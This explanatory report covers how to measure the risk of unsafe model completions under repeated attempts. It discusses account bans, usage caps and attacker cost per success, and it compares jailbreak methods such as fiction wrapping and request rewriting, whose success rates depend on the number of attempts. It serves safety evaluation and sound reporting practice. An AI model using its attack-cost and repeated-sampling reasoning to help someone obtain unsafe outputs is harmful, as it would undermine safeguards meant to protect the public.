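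OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary restrictions and mentions a seven-day period. The restrictions may apply to one user if the business supplies identifiers, or to the whole organization if it does not. OpenAI may also ban a person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's repost of OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*.

Anthropic also warns, suspends and bans users. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition). In the latest period, 398,000 users appealed and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

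The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they do not show how well Anthropic stops repeated harmful requests. The rise could reflect more users, more abuse, better detection or more duplicate accounts. To calculate how often bans stop users before they get an unsafe completion, an outsider would need to know how many attempts an account typically makes before a ban and how often banned users return. These documents give neither number.

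A developer could also limit the number of draws in advance. At p = 0.01%, allowing 100 draws keeps the chance of at least one unsafe completion to about 1%. Davidov and colleagues calculate lower bounds on the number of draws until the first unsafe completion. They suggest using these bounds to set usage limits and applying stronger checks to prompts with low bounds, although the bounds can be wrong for the most dangerous prompts. A developer can't enforce any of these limits on a model that people can download and run themselves.

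### Choosing a measure of risk

When a single unsafe answer can do severe and lasting damage, the at-least-one probability is the right measure, and N should count every user's samples. A usage limit might hold each person's risk to 1%, but if 1,000 people independently use their full allowance, the chance that at least one of them gets an unsafe completion is over 99.99%.

For common, less severe harms, the expected number of unsafe completions, perhaps weighted by severity, reflects a developer's improvements even when the probability of at least one barely changes. For example, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% over a million replies prevents about 9,000 unsafe completions, but the probability of at least one stays close to 1.

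When an attacker pays for each draw, the average cost of a success is useful to know. If each draw costs c, including the cost of checking the answer, a success takes 1/p draws on average and so costs c/p on average. At one cent a draw and p = 0.01%, that is $100.

Bans add the price of new accounts. If an account costs A, the average cost of a success, apart from the first account, is

(c + dA) / p.

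With d = 1% and accounts at $5 each, the cost rises from $100 to $600. If accounts are free, detection adds nothing to the cost. A developer gains more from halving p, which doubles the whole cost, than from doubling d, which raises only the part that comes from accounts.

An average cost can deter someone who wants a steady supply of unsafe completions, but it gives less assurance against a single catastrophe. At p = 0.01%, one attacker in 100 succeeds within 100 draws, which cost $1 in total. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance, severity and attack cost separately, because combining them into one score can hide how much each contributes.

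### What a safety report should disclose

A single attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that wraps requests in fiction with one that rewrites them. At first the fiction method had one answer per request and succeeded on 32%, while the rewriting method had up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64%. When both had at most five, the fiction method succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. (The change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers does not explain the whole reversal.)

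Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. A success rate from one attempt per request and a success rate from the best of 50 attempts estimate different quantities, even on the same model and requests. The paper likens comparing them to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for the other.

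Decoding settings matter for the same reason. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt changed little except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts spread over many more values as the temperature rose. This spread affects ASR@N, and the average alone would not show it. Reports should therefore state the temperature, any truncation, the system instructions and whether filters were on.

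The judge needs to be described in the same detail, including which model or people labeled the answers, what instructions and threshold they used, and how often they agreed with independent human labels. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing unaltered requests with the same number of attempts as the attack. This separates what the attack adds from what repetition alone achieves.

The most useful addition would be the number of draws and unsafe completions for each prompt. For 300 prompts, a developer could publish these 300 pairs of numbers without revealing the prompts themselves. Readers could then calculate ASR@N for any N up to the number of draws, see whether a few prompts account for most of the risk, and fit their own forecasts. If the attacker adapts, the report should also give the results in order.

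Published practice is moving partway toward this. In its tests of attackers who adapt over a conversation, OpenAI now reports how often Astra resists all n attempts, for increasing n. This is one minus the attack success rate at n, so it shows how the risk grows with more attempts. But OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, and the curve alone does not show which requests failed. A similar curve for the complete system, with filters and account bans active, would come much closer to the risk to the public.
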